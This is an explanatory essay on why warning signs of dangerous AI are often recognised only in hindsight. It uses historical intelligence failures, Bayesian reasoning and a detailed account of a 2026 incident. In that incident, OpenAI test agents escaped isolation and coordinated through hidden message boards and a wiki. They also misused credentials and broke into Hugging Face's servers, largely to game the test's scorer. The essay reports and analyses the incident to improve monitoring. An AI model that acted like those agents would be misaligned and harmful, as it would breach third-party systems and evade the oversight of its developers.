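# Why the first warning signs of dangerous AI may be recognised only in hindsight

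## What counts as an early warning sign, and how one can be missed

Early warning in AI means noticing that a system or the pace of progress is becoming dangerous while there is still time to act. Governments, AI companies and outside researchers attempt this mostly by testing new models, collecting incident reports and tracking how fast abilities grow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI abilities improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A common, stronger complaint is that people can recognise the signs that matter only after the harm has shown which ones they were. People mean quite different things by this, and whether it is true depends a good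 deal on which meaning they have in mind.

### The terms

An *early warning sign* is an observation that makes a harmful change or event more probable and is available before it happens. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported "early signs" of AI speeding up the development of AI (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). An observation qualifies even if it only raises the chance of a disaster from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. The disaster is still unlikely, so ignoring the sign will usually have no bad consequences.

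*Lead time* is the time between a sign becoming available and the last moment when acting on it would help. For example, a test on 1 March might show that a model can break into hospital networks. If the model goes on sale on 1 June and the safeguards take two months to build, work on them must start by 1 April, so the lead time is one month.

A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability, named in advance, at which a developer promises extra safeguards or a halt. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) quotes one from Google's safety framework, for a model that could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. A *tripwire* is a threshold that, when crossed, should trigger a fixed response without further debate. For example, a company might commit to withholding any model that can talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction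 until ordinary users have no easy way of getting that help. Karnofsky left several dangerous abilities off the list of proposed tripwires because another ability already on it looked like a good early warning of them.

A *warning shot* is a harmful or nearly harmful AI incident, short of catastrophe, that reveals a larger danger. When agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, a commentator quoted by Common Dreams called the break-in "a quintessential warning shot". Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, would rather have such incidents early, because weaker systems are easier to control and researchers then have longer to work on the problem. Carlsmith also expects fewer of them as systems become more capable, whether or not the systems are safer, so a year with few incidents is weaker evidence of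 safety than it seems.

People are watching *frontier models*, the most capable AI models of their time. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on AI transparency, defines them as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the definition is reviewed yearly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines them by capability, with no fixed amount of computing. People are also watching for *transformative AI*, which would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) points out that nobody has made clear what "comparable to" the industrial revolution would mean in practice, which makes transformative AI harder to recognise in advance.

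### Three ways to miss a sign

"Only clear in hindsight" can mean that nobody observed the sign, that someone observed it and judged it harmless, or that someone judged it serious and still nobody acted. The economist Thomas Schelling deliberately grouped such failures together in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). He uses "surprise" to cover dangers that occur to no one, dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling, and procrastination. This fairly describes how surprise feels to a government, but it is less useful for preventing the next one, because these failures need largely different remedies.

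All three failures preceded the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes a method that US intelligence had worked out in the decades after Pearl Harbor. Analysts think through how a surprise attack might come, list the indicators of the worst possibilities, collect intelligence on those indicators, and then set up defences or at least an earlier alarm. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never did this for aircraft used as weapons. The commission believes that if the center had tried, its analysts would soon have identified the plotters' main constraint, which was finding a suicide operative able to fly a large jet, and would then have known what to look for.

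Somebody had noticed part of the warning sign before the September 11 attacks. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an Oman Observer opinion article by the head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, recalls the "Phoenix memo" of summer 2001, which flagged an "inordinate number" of people of interest at Arizona flight schools. *Anticipating Surprises by Expanding a Risk Assessment's Possibility Space Into the Unknown*, a paper on risk analysis, makes the broader point that various agencies between them held all the knowledge needed to anticipate the attack. People often miss a warning sign, then, because nobody observes enough of it. The remedy is to decide beforehand which observations would matter, build the tests that produce them, and bring the results together in one place.

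In August 1999, according to the 9/11 Commission, the intelligence office of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator, summarised the hijacking threat from Osama bin Laden and included a "suicide hijacking operation" among its scenarios. The analysts thought it unlikely because they assumed hijackers would want to bargain for the release of prisoners, which a suicide mission would not allow. Looking harder for threats would have done little to help, since they had already identified the right scenario and dismissed it. The commission remarks that further analysis could have shed light on their assumption. In such cases, it helps to give someone the job of challenging the reassuring interpretation, and to write down the assumption behind it so that colleagues can return to it when new facts come in.

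People can also understand a warning and still be unable to act on it. In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said that they could scramble fighters but would need to go to the president for rules of engagement, and no mechanism existed for doing so. The exercise ended without a clear resolution. A better detector would not have changed that, because everyone there had already been told the danger. They lacked an agreed response and someone with the authority to order it, both of which a tripwire should provide.

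Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman, who study management, describe a similar sequence. According to the summary of their article in Istari's *Predictable Surprises*, an organisation has to recognise a threat, make it a priority and mobilise resources against it, and failure at any stage leaves it exposed. But Bazerman does not think the stages are cleanly separate. Asked in the Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014) why people brush off difficult information, he said that the answer to whether someone failed to notice, or noticed and did not act, is often "somewhere in the middle". A busy person might see something odd, suspect that the explanation would be unwelcome, and not look into it. This looks like a failure to observe from the outside, but new instruments will not fix it if the same person is responsible for reading them.

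### Why the past looks clearer

In hindsight, warning signs nearly always seem clearer than they did to the people involved. One explanation is that later observers understand the episode better because they have more evidence. Investigators gather logs, documents and testimony that no single person had beforehand, and because they know the outcome, they can identify which of the many odd events were connected to it. The other explanation is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was or how firmly they had predicted it.

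Hindsight can both clarify what happened and distort how people remember it, often in the same case. The 9/11 Commission warned that its own view was subject to both effects. As documents accumulate, the bare facts become clearer, but the surviving memories become "colored by what happened and what was written about it later". Before judging anyone, the Commission therefore asked whether insights that seem obvious now would have meant anything at the time, given what people could reasonably have known or done.

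A reviewer can test whether a warning sign was missed by setting aside everything that came to light after the supposed miss and trusting what people wrote at the time over what they now recall. If the sign still looks serious, somebody missed it. If it looks serious only in light of documents that surfaced later, the lesson is to get such evidence sooner. If it was ambiguous then and would still be ambiguous to someone who didn't know the outcome, there may be no lesson except that the next ambiguous sign will be just as hard to interpret.

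Feeling that one should have seen something coming doesn't establish that it was foreseeable. The forum post *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes developments its author had failed to foresee, including that companies would routinely connect early general-purpose AI to the internet. The author felt that a little more effort would have been enough, but adds that this may be hindsight bias. A reply gave better evidence by pointing to publications from 2015 and 2018 that had discussed the financial incentives to deploy increasingly sophisticated systems, though another reader complained that the reasoning had been hidden in chapter 22 of a book. The author is more forgiving about not foreseeing the public alarm after ChatGPT's release, since people who expected AI to advance in sudden jumps had little reason to anticipate a stage at which the public could try out a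 half-capable system.

### Events with a date and changes without one

A warning sign can be a distinct event or a gradual change. When a smoke detector goes off, the household may decide that it is burnt toast, but nobody disputes that the alarm sounded, or when. If a river rises two centimetres a day, though, no day stands out as the day the flood began, and people can argue for weeks over whether this is ordinary spring water or the start of something worse.

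An AI incident such as the intrusion at Hugging Face resembles the smoke detector, while changes in the pace or ability of AI resemble the river. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages: people writing code on laptops from 2021 to 2023, chatbots supplying short snippets until 2025, then agents writing and editing whole files. The boundaries are whole years, which is probably as precise as they can be. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* reports the company's results on an internal test of making training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the original speed in May 2025, and by April 2026 the then unreleased Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours for a fourfold gain. The models passed that mark at some point in those eleven months,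 but it is hard to see why anyone would have raised an alarm that day. Anthropic also did not publish how much of its models' recent improvement came from AI doing the research and how much from added computing power, data and human work, so outsiders can see the improvement without knowing what caused it.

Transformative AI is defined by comparison with the industrial revolution, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date in Britain to between the mid-eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries. If the comparison holds, the arrival of transformative AI would presumably have no exact date either.

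A threshold can give a gradual change a date. If a line is painted on the pier of a bridge, a slowly rising river reaches it on a particular day, and a capability threshold works the same way for a slowly growing ability. A gradual change can also produce an event by itself, as when the river overflows its bank. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), on how people might lose control of an advanced AI system, borrows Hemingway's line about going bankrupt: "Gradually, and then suddenly." If that is right, an incident with a date may be only the first visible part of a change that began long before. The distinction between sudden and gradual change still matters for the response. Qiao and colleagues recommend prompt containment for harms that occur often and spread fast, and sustained monitoring with early adjustment where effects build up over time. For consequences that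 would be widespread and hard to reverse, they want tests and thresholds in place before anyone deploys the system.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim about hindsight is that nobody can recognise the first signs of a dangerous change in time to act on them, and the weak claim is that people usually do not. A single well-documented case in which someone recognised a sign early enough to act, using the information available at the time, would refute the strong claim, at least for that kind of danger. Testing the weak claim requires counting successes as well as failures, which is difficult because successes attract little attention and are seldom officially investigated.

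Derbyshire and Aven's *Out of sight but still in mind* (2024) lists four events that should not have come as a surprise but did: the 2008 financial crisis, 9/11, Covid-19 and the Hamas assault on Israel. If they are right, these events count against the strong claim, since "should not" implies that someone could have known. The list is consistent with the weak claim but doesn't establish it, because it includes only failures. Schelling also supports only the weak claim, since he said that people wait until they are sure and that this is "usually" too late.

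The strong claim is hardest to defend where someone recognised a sign as serious but nobody acted. The Oman Observer article says that urgency to understand the warnings before September 2001 came "only in hindsight". But it also cites engineers who warned that cold could damage the seals of the space shuttle Challenger before it exploded in 1986, and analyses that predicted a tsunami too large for the Fukushima nuclear plant's defences. In both cases, people recognised the danger beforehand. The strong claim is most plausible for gradual changes, where a real acceleration and a run of lucky results can look identical for months. If it holds there, precautions have to be in place before any sign appears, because a warning system would report too late to help. If only the weak claim holds, a better warning system is worth building.

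## The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The intrusion at Hugging Face is a good test of the strong claim, because OpenAI has published dates for much of what its staff saw beforehand. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, it left off some of the safeguards on its public products. It intended the agents, each a copy of a model working through a task with software tools, to stay isolated from one another and from the internet, but they didn't. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to look for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked so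 that they could cheat it.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. The company's investigators chose the events after they knew the outcome, so the list leaves out the irrelevant information that surrounded these signs at the time.

### Two signs in May

The trouble began with tasks that agents had no proper way to complete. On 8 May an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents it could not open. It tried to get online, failed, and left a stray file in a shared store of software packages. (OpenAI has since traced the first such file to 20 April.) On 12 May another agent left a note in the store asking other agents for a file it was missing. On 13 May an agent from the same experiment, which was allowed internet access, looked for that file on Hugging Face using a credential that belonged to one of the site's users. Other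 agents found the notes the same day and added their own, and over time agents came to use the store as a message board.

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed the search on Hugging Face when it happened. This was a failure to observe, since the company had the records from which it later reconstructed the episode. An agent using a stranger's credential to fetch a missing file was odd enough to justify a closer look, but it would have been hard to predict a break-in from it.

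Around 26 May, agents found a way onto the internet through the store. At about the same time, OpenAI writes, "an internal team" observed an agent using the message board and instances of internet access that the rules did not allow. The company has not named the team or published what its members concluded. They may have thought the behaviour harmless, or thought it serious and told nobody who could stop it. Either would be consistent with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account from the same day as the technical report. In it, the company blames weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated early warning signs of misalignment", meaning signs that a model was acting against its developers' intentions.

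Some retellings omit this uncertainty. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes the team's observation as something that OpenAI "knew in late May". Using "OpenAI" for everyone involved obscures the fact that members of one team knew something and the people who later had to make the decisions apparently did not hear it from them.

### The alert of 27 June

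On Saturday 27 June, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program checks many network connections to see which respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the package store as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation could continue.

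Two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI's own responders correctly described the method of coordination that the attack would depend on. They understood much of the warning sign without knowing the outcome, but they underestimated its importance and judged it tolerable. This counts against the strong claim that such signs can be recognised only in hindsight, at least for this kind of danger.

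According to OpenAI's timeline, agents had gained administrator control of the store on the evening of 26 June and created two accounts for themselves. When responders examined the store on 5 July, they found an unauthorised account and treated the matter as a security incident. OpenAI does not say whether anyone checked the list of accounts on 27 June. If the accounts were visible that day, a fairly ordinary check would have found evidence much harder to dismiss than a port sweep.

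The company has not published the on-call staff's reasons either. One plausible reason is that models are supposed to hack in ExploitGym, so a burst of traffic that looks like hacking can seem a normal part of the test. The aviation analysts who dismissed the possibility of a suicide hijacking in 1999 also made a sensible assumption that was wrong. But this account of the staff's reasoning is a guess, and they may have had better grounds.

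Nothing OpenAI has published shows whether the on-call staff knew of the late May observation. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, describes both events but doesn't connect the people involved. The outside reviewers couldn't settle the question, because their scope excluded the May events and OpenAI's own investigation process, and they saw only one agent transcript from before 6 July. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, but they said this in late July and August, so it doesn't show that anyone had noticed the pattern by June. The question is important because the on-call staff's advice is much harder to defend if they had heard about May and were seeing the same behaviour a month later, now with a port sweep added, than if they were judging a single strange event.

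### The outage and the restart

The agents' traffic knocked the store out of service late on 4 July. The next day, responders found the unauthorised account and other signs that someone or something had taken administrator control. They quickly took the store offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew of, told the software's maker, and brought up a rebuilt version. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

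The response to the compromised software was prompt, but the agents' cooperation was a separate problem. According to OpenAI, the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. The leaders could have learned of it without any new tool if someone had passed on what colleagues had already written down or at least knew.

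Rebuilding the store wiped the message board as a side effect. By 8 July, the day after the restart, agents had created a new one and were back on the internet. OpenAI notes that the model behind them had trained while the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed. The rebuild did not remove whatever the model had learned during that time.

### From the break-in to the tracing

On 10 July agents collected credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, and on 11 July they got into the company's servers. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. HiddenLayer, a security company, cites Hugging Face's count of roughly 17,600 attacker actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI starts its account on 8 July, when the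 agents got back online, and dates the break-in to 11–13 July.

OpenAI had a system that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct but was not running it on these evaluations, so the failure during these days was again a failure to observe. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, because many agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but does not know which one.

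Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI's responders to another ExploitGym run. At first they saw no link to Hugging Face, but this time they stopped the evaluations. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and reported that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July.

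If 11 July was the last day on which stopping the agents would have protected Hugging Face, the late May observation gave about 46 days' warning, the June alert gave 14, and the discoveries of 5 July gave six. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, had it been running, would have paged the security team "more than a day" before the breach. That would have been useful, and perhaps sufficient, but staff had already had far more warning from cruder tools. The estimate is also uncertain, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at catching such behaviour in its retrospective review. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on the same incident is weak evidence of how it would have performed in July.

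### "Could have" and "should have"

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI writes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its shorter account of the same date it writes that they "should have". "Could have" means only that the signals held enough information for someone to act on. "Should have" implies that staff made a mistake given what they knew at the time. That is hard to reconcile with the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight", because staff can hardly be faulted for missing something that only hindsight reveals.

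Published accounts quote OpenAI's admission differently. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes "could have", while *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (IANS, 2026) quotes "should have". OpenAI has not explained the difference, which may only be loose editing. From the public facts, "should have" seems right for the June alert, because the responders had already identified the message board. For 13 May, the evidence seems to support only "could have".

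The first public account, published by OpenAI on 21 July, described the test environment as "highly isolated", credited the company's security team with discovering the activity, and mentioned no earlier signs (OpenAI, 2026). At a security conference on 5 August, company staff traced the story back to May. The intrusion therefore looked much more surprising to outsiders who judged it in July than it would have after the August account.

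OpenAI now requires its responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts from its reasoning monitors, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing is therefore the default when they are unsure, whereas in June the evaluation continued because nobody saw sufficient reason to stop it.

The company had paused a model over strange behaviour even before that. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), dated 20 July, describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff paused access after they saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not caught. It would be useful to know why those failures led to a pause when the June alert did not.

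### What outsiders found in September

In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found further traces of the May activity. According to *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the site's servers as early as 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the activity resembled an attempt to map the network or test it for a way in. They stressed that they had no evidence of a breach in May, and neither they nor OpenAI found evidence that the probing was part of the July attack.

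OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event in its technical report and had privately told Hugging Face about the newly found activity. The report did disclose the event, but only some of what happened. It describes an agent using one exposed credential to look for a file, which would suggest a clumsy search to a reader, whereas the researchers were describing tests of the site's defences.

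Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called the May activity a "clear warning sign", and Wiedermann-Moeller said that catching it could have prevented the July attack. Both claims can hold without a direct link between the two events, because agents that went to Hugging Face with other people's accounts in May were more likely to do so again in July. Calling the sign "clear" is harder to accept, because Wiedermann-Moeller went looking in September, knowing which company, site and agents to look for. Nobody had those clues in May, and Hugging Face, whose servers received the files, is not known to have spotted them.

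The Nightingale Collective had already found another sign from the same weeks. OpenAI agents working on a different kind of task had turned a dormant German programming wiki into a message board. Willison (2026) gives the dates in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The agents started posting on 24 May. On 2 June a volunteer moderator cleaned up the pages as spam, which was a sensible way for anyone running a wiki to read them. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June and stopped on 22 June.

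Why the agents stopped matters for the June alert. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that their activity ended abruptly after visits from people or systems linked to OpenAI. The researchers infer that employees had found the agents and shut them down. If so, someone at OpenAI stopped one group of agents five days before colleagues allowed another group with a message board to continue. But the inference rests on visitor records, and OpenAI has not said when it learned of the wiki. Reuters, as quoted by Willison, reported on 4 September that officials had known for "weeks", which is too vague to date the discovery.

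### A warning about AI or a badly built test

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that people in the field were asking whether it was the last one they would get, since the next AI would be smarter. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

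Some security engineers see the intrusion as a much more familiar kind of problem. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it a "major security operational failure". OpenAI took a model that was good at finding weaknesses, told it to be persistent, and put it in an environment where every agent could reach the same service. Horatau argues that engineers have known for decades that such enclosures eventually fail, and so they add further barriers and watch for the failure. Horatau also notes that material left over from the first compromise later helped agents regain administrator access. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* likewise finds the agents' movement through the network "not fundamentally different" from what defenders already face, apart from its speed.

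Horatau argues persuasively that better isolation would probably have stopped the agents from getting out, and that it required no new theory of AI. The argument explains less well why the agents kept trying, which better isolation at OpenAI would not have changed. OpenAI's review of one training run behind the main model found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Agents on the wiki behaved similarly in a different environment. Sabin adds that Anthropic and Meta have since reported their own models hacking real systems during tests.

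The dispute affects which signs people think were missed. A security engineer would point to the port sweep and the unauthorised accounts, which any competent team should know how to handle. Someone worried about AI would point to the notes that agents left for each other in May, for which no standard response existed. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not always fit its categories for safety or security incidents. On 27 June the responders had both kinds of sign in a single case, which may be partly why nobody treated it as clearly theirs to stop.

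### What a fair judgement would need

The judgement of the people involved could change if OpenAI published what the May team concluded, whom it told, and what the on-call staff checked before giving their advice. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its processes shaped the response. The outside reviewers had six days on site, and OpenAI chose which dates they could examine. METR praised the company's openness with transcripts and staff, but an investigation of the agents' behaviour could not establish whether the people involved were at fault. Reuters, again as quoted by Willison, reported that attempts to widen the company's internal investigation met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged the investigation.

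The most important missing number is how many similar alerts proved harmless. If nearly all were harmless, one bad outcome is weak evidence that letting a run continue was a poor policy. The closest count comes from a different system. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, from tens of millions of runs. Many came from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest severity level.

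That is around 200 alerts a month for staff to review. OpenAI has the records to determine how bad a mistake it was to advise against a halt. The mistake was understandable if the on-call team saw port sweeps from hacking tests at anywhere near 200 a month and the earlier ones had all turned out to be harmless, but it was a bad one if the team had seen only two or three and none had involved agents leaving each other messages.

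## Why a sign means little until the outcome is known

The number of harmless alerts at OpenAI matters because it is easy to confuse the probability of a warning sign, given that a disaster is coming, with the probability that a disaster is coming, given the sign. Investigators who work backwards from disasters learn about the first probability. Whoever is on duty when the sign appears needs to know the second, which can be very low even if the sign comes before almost every disaster.

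Statisticians call this confusion the prosecutor's fallacy. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, illustrate it with a California trial. A mathematics instructor testified that a randomly chosen person had less than one chance in 12 million of matching the victim's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched it. But someone who matches isn't almost certain to be guilty, because several people among millions may fit the description, most of them innocent. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968.

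### One anomaly in a thousand

Suppose an AI company records 100,000 anomalies in the behaviour of its agents, and one in 1,000 precedes a serious incident. A review flags 90% of these true precursors and 5% of the harmless anomalies. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 true precursors and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless anomalies. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged anomalies, or about 1.8%, precede a serious incident.

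Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any set of numbers. If D means "a serious incident follows", S means "the review flags the anomaly" and the vertical bar means "given", the rule is:

P(D | S) = P(S | D) × P(D) / P(S)

P(S | D) is 0.9, and the base rate, P(D), is 0.001. The review flags 5.085% of all anomalies, so P(S) is 0.05085. By Bayes' theorem, P(D | S) is 0.9 × 0.001 / 0.05085, or about 0.0177.

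Before the review, the odds that an anomaly is a true precursor are 1 to 999. A flag is 18 times as common among true precursors as among harmless anomalies (90% against 5%), so a flag raises the odds to 18 to 999. That factor of 18, the *likelihood ratio*, measures the strength of the sign.

Investigators will find a flag after 90% of incidents, and it will look as though the review worked and somebody ignored the flag. But for each flag that preceded an incident, the reviewer also received about 55 that came to nothing, and may have had no way to tell them apart. A flag still raises the probability of an incident from 0.1% to 1.8%. Whether that justifies stopping work depends on how much would be lost by stopping and how much harm an incident would do.

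The result depends heavily on the base rate, often the number people know least about. If one anomaly in 50 preceded an incident, a flag from the same review would be correct 27% of the time. A company that has just deployed a new kind of agent may not know which of these base rates applies.

When the event being warned about is rare, someone who dismisses every warning will usually be right. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), an article by the political scientist Richard Betts, repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Year after year, worried colleagues predicted war. He told them each time that it would not happen, and reputedly said he was "only wrong twice".

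### Two flags in two teams

Weak signs can quickly become strong in combination. Suppose a second team reviews the same anomaly with the same accuracy as the first, and the two teams' mistakes are unrelated. If both flag the anomaly, each flag multiplies the odds of an incident by 18, bringing them to 324 to 999, a probability of about 24%. A third independent flag would raise it to 85%.

If the teams don't talk to each other, though, each sees only a flag that implies a probability of 1.8%, and may reasonably treat it like all the others. The company has enough evidence to justify a probability of 24%, but no single employee does. An investigator who later reads both files will see the combined evidence and may wonder how anyone missed it. The late May observation and the June alert at OpenAI may have been such a pair, if the on-call staff had not heard about the May observation.

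Before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Army and Navy in Hawaii did not share all their evidence with each other. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) reports that the Army's intelligence staff did not receive the Navy's war warning of 27 November, although the Army's commander knew of it. The Navy also did not tell them that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes, which often means that a country expects to abandon its consulates within days. The Army in turn withheld what it knew about a suspected code in Japanese weather broadcasts, which turned out to be a false lead. Sharing everything would have spread this false lead too, and both services had orders to limit circulation to protect their sources.

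Multiplying the odds is valid only if the flags are independent. If both teams apply the same rule to the same log, they will always agree, and the probability that a flagged anomaly is a true precursor stays at 1.8% however many flags it gets. More often the overlap is partial. Suppose the other team flags 95% of the true precursors that the original reviewers caught, but also flags half, instead of 5%, of the harmless anomalies that they wrongly flagged. Then both teams flag about 86 true precursors and 2,500 harmless anomalies, and the probability is only 3.3%. Someone who sees only the two flags can't tell whether the probability is 24% or 3%. Two monitors built on the same AI model probably share many of their mistakes, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems.

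Pearl Harbor also provides an example of dependent signs. The US Navy was using two radio stations to listen for the Japanese carriers and heard nothing for days. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, point out in effect that if neither station was working, this silence would carry no information, however many days it lasted. Independent evidence has to come from another source. Copple writes that an hour before the attack, radar operators reported aircraft approaching, and the officer on duty assumed they were American bombers due from the mainland. He didn't try to reach them by radio, a check that would have taken little effort and was unlikely to fail for the same reason as his assumption.

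### Missed precursors and false alarms

A stricter review would raise fewer false alarms but miss more true precursors, and a more lenient one would do the opposite. The table compares the original review with two invented alternatives, applied to the same 100,000 anomalies.

| Review | True precursors flagged | True precursors missed | Harmless anomalies flagged | Chance that a flag is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
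| Strict (flags 50% of precursors, 0.5% of harmless) | 50 | 50 | about 500 | 9% |
| Original (90% and 5%) | 90 | 10 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Lenient (99% and 20%) | 99 | 1 | 19,980 | 0.5% |

The lenient review misses only one precursor, but staff have to handle more than 20,000 flags. Under the strict review, nearly one flag in ten marks a real precursor, so people might take each one seriously, but half of the precursors go unflagged. After an incident, critics can fault the strict review for missing the sign, or the lenient one for producing so many false flags that the sign was hard to find.

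Statisticians plot this trade-off as an ROC curve, which shows, for each setting of a test, the share of true cases it catches and the share of harmless cases it flags. Changing the setting only moves the test along its curve, so to catch more precursors without more false alarms, the company needs better evidence or a better way of reading it. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends estimating the curve from the available data before relying on a warning signal, because the data may be too poor for any setting to work well.

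False alarms can also cause later misses. In May 1973 the Israeli command thought an attack more likely than it did that October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. David Elazar, the chief of staff, had been wrong in May. According to a note in Betts's article, he complained that after that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and so he failed to influence his colleagues in October, when he was right.

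An adversary can produce false alarms on purpose. According to Copple, Egypt held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal from the late 1960s, partly so that Israeli analysts would get used to seeing troops gather there. Each harmless exercise made the next build-up weaker evidence of war. Routine hacking tests like ExploitGym can unintentionally have the same effect.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

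Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of how warnings get lost. Wohlstetter calls the intelligence that pointed to what Japan did "signals" and the conflicting reports that pointed elsewhere "noise". *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) quotes her conclusion that the United States had the relevant materials but also "a plethora of irrelevant ones". She found plenty of evidence for each of the wrong interpretations, which "appeared wrong only after the event".

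In its dispatch of 27 November, reproduced in *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, the Navy gave "a war warning" and said it expected an aggressive move within days. But it named the Philippines, the Thai or Kra peninsula and possibly Borneo as the likely targets. Other intelligence suggested Siberia or the Panama Canal, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. An officer in Hawaii could have taken the dispatch seriously and still expected the attack to fall thousands of miles away.

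Blum and Paté-Cornell tried to work out what a careful analyst using Bayes' rule would have concluded. They put the probability that the Japanese task force's carriers would strike Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, at 6.2% before diplomacy broke down and the task force formed, and at 9.5% afterwards. The probability for Manila Bay in the Philippines rose from 55.3% to 85.5%. Their analyst then updates the estimates every half-day to account for the radio silence. Manila gradually becomes a less likely immediate target, since ships near the Philippines should have arrived by then. But silence was about as likely if the carriers were in home port as if they were crossing the open Pacific. On 6 December, the day before the attack, the probability of an attack on Oahu within a week was still only 2.5%.

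These figures are reconstructions by two people who knew what had happened, and different assumptions would change them. If anything, though, hindsight should have pushed the figure for Oahu up. It is striking that a method designed to use every available signal still left the true target looking so unlikely. (With the costs that Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed, their model recommends an alert for Oahu anyway, because an alert was so cheap compared with a successful attack.)

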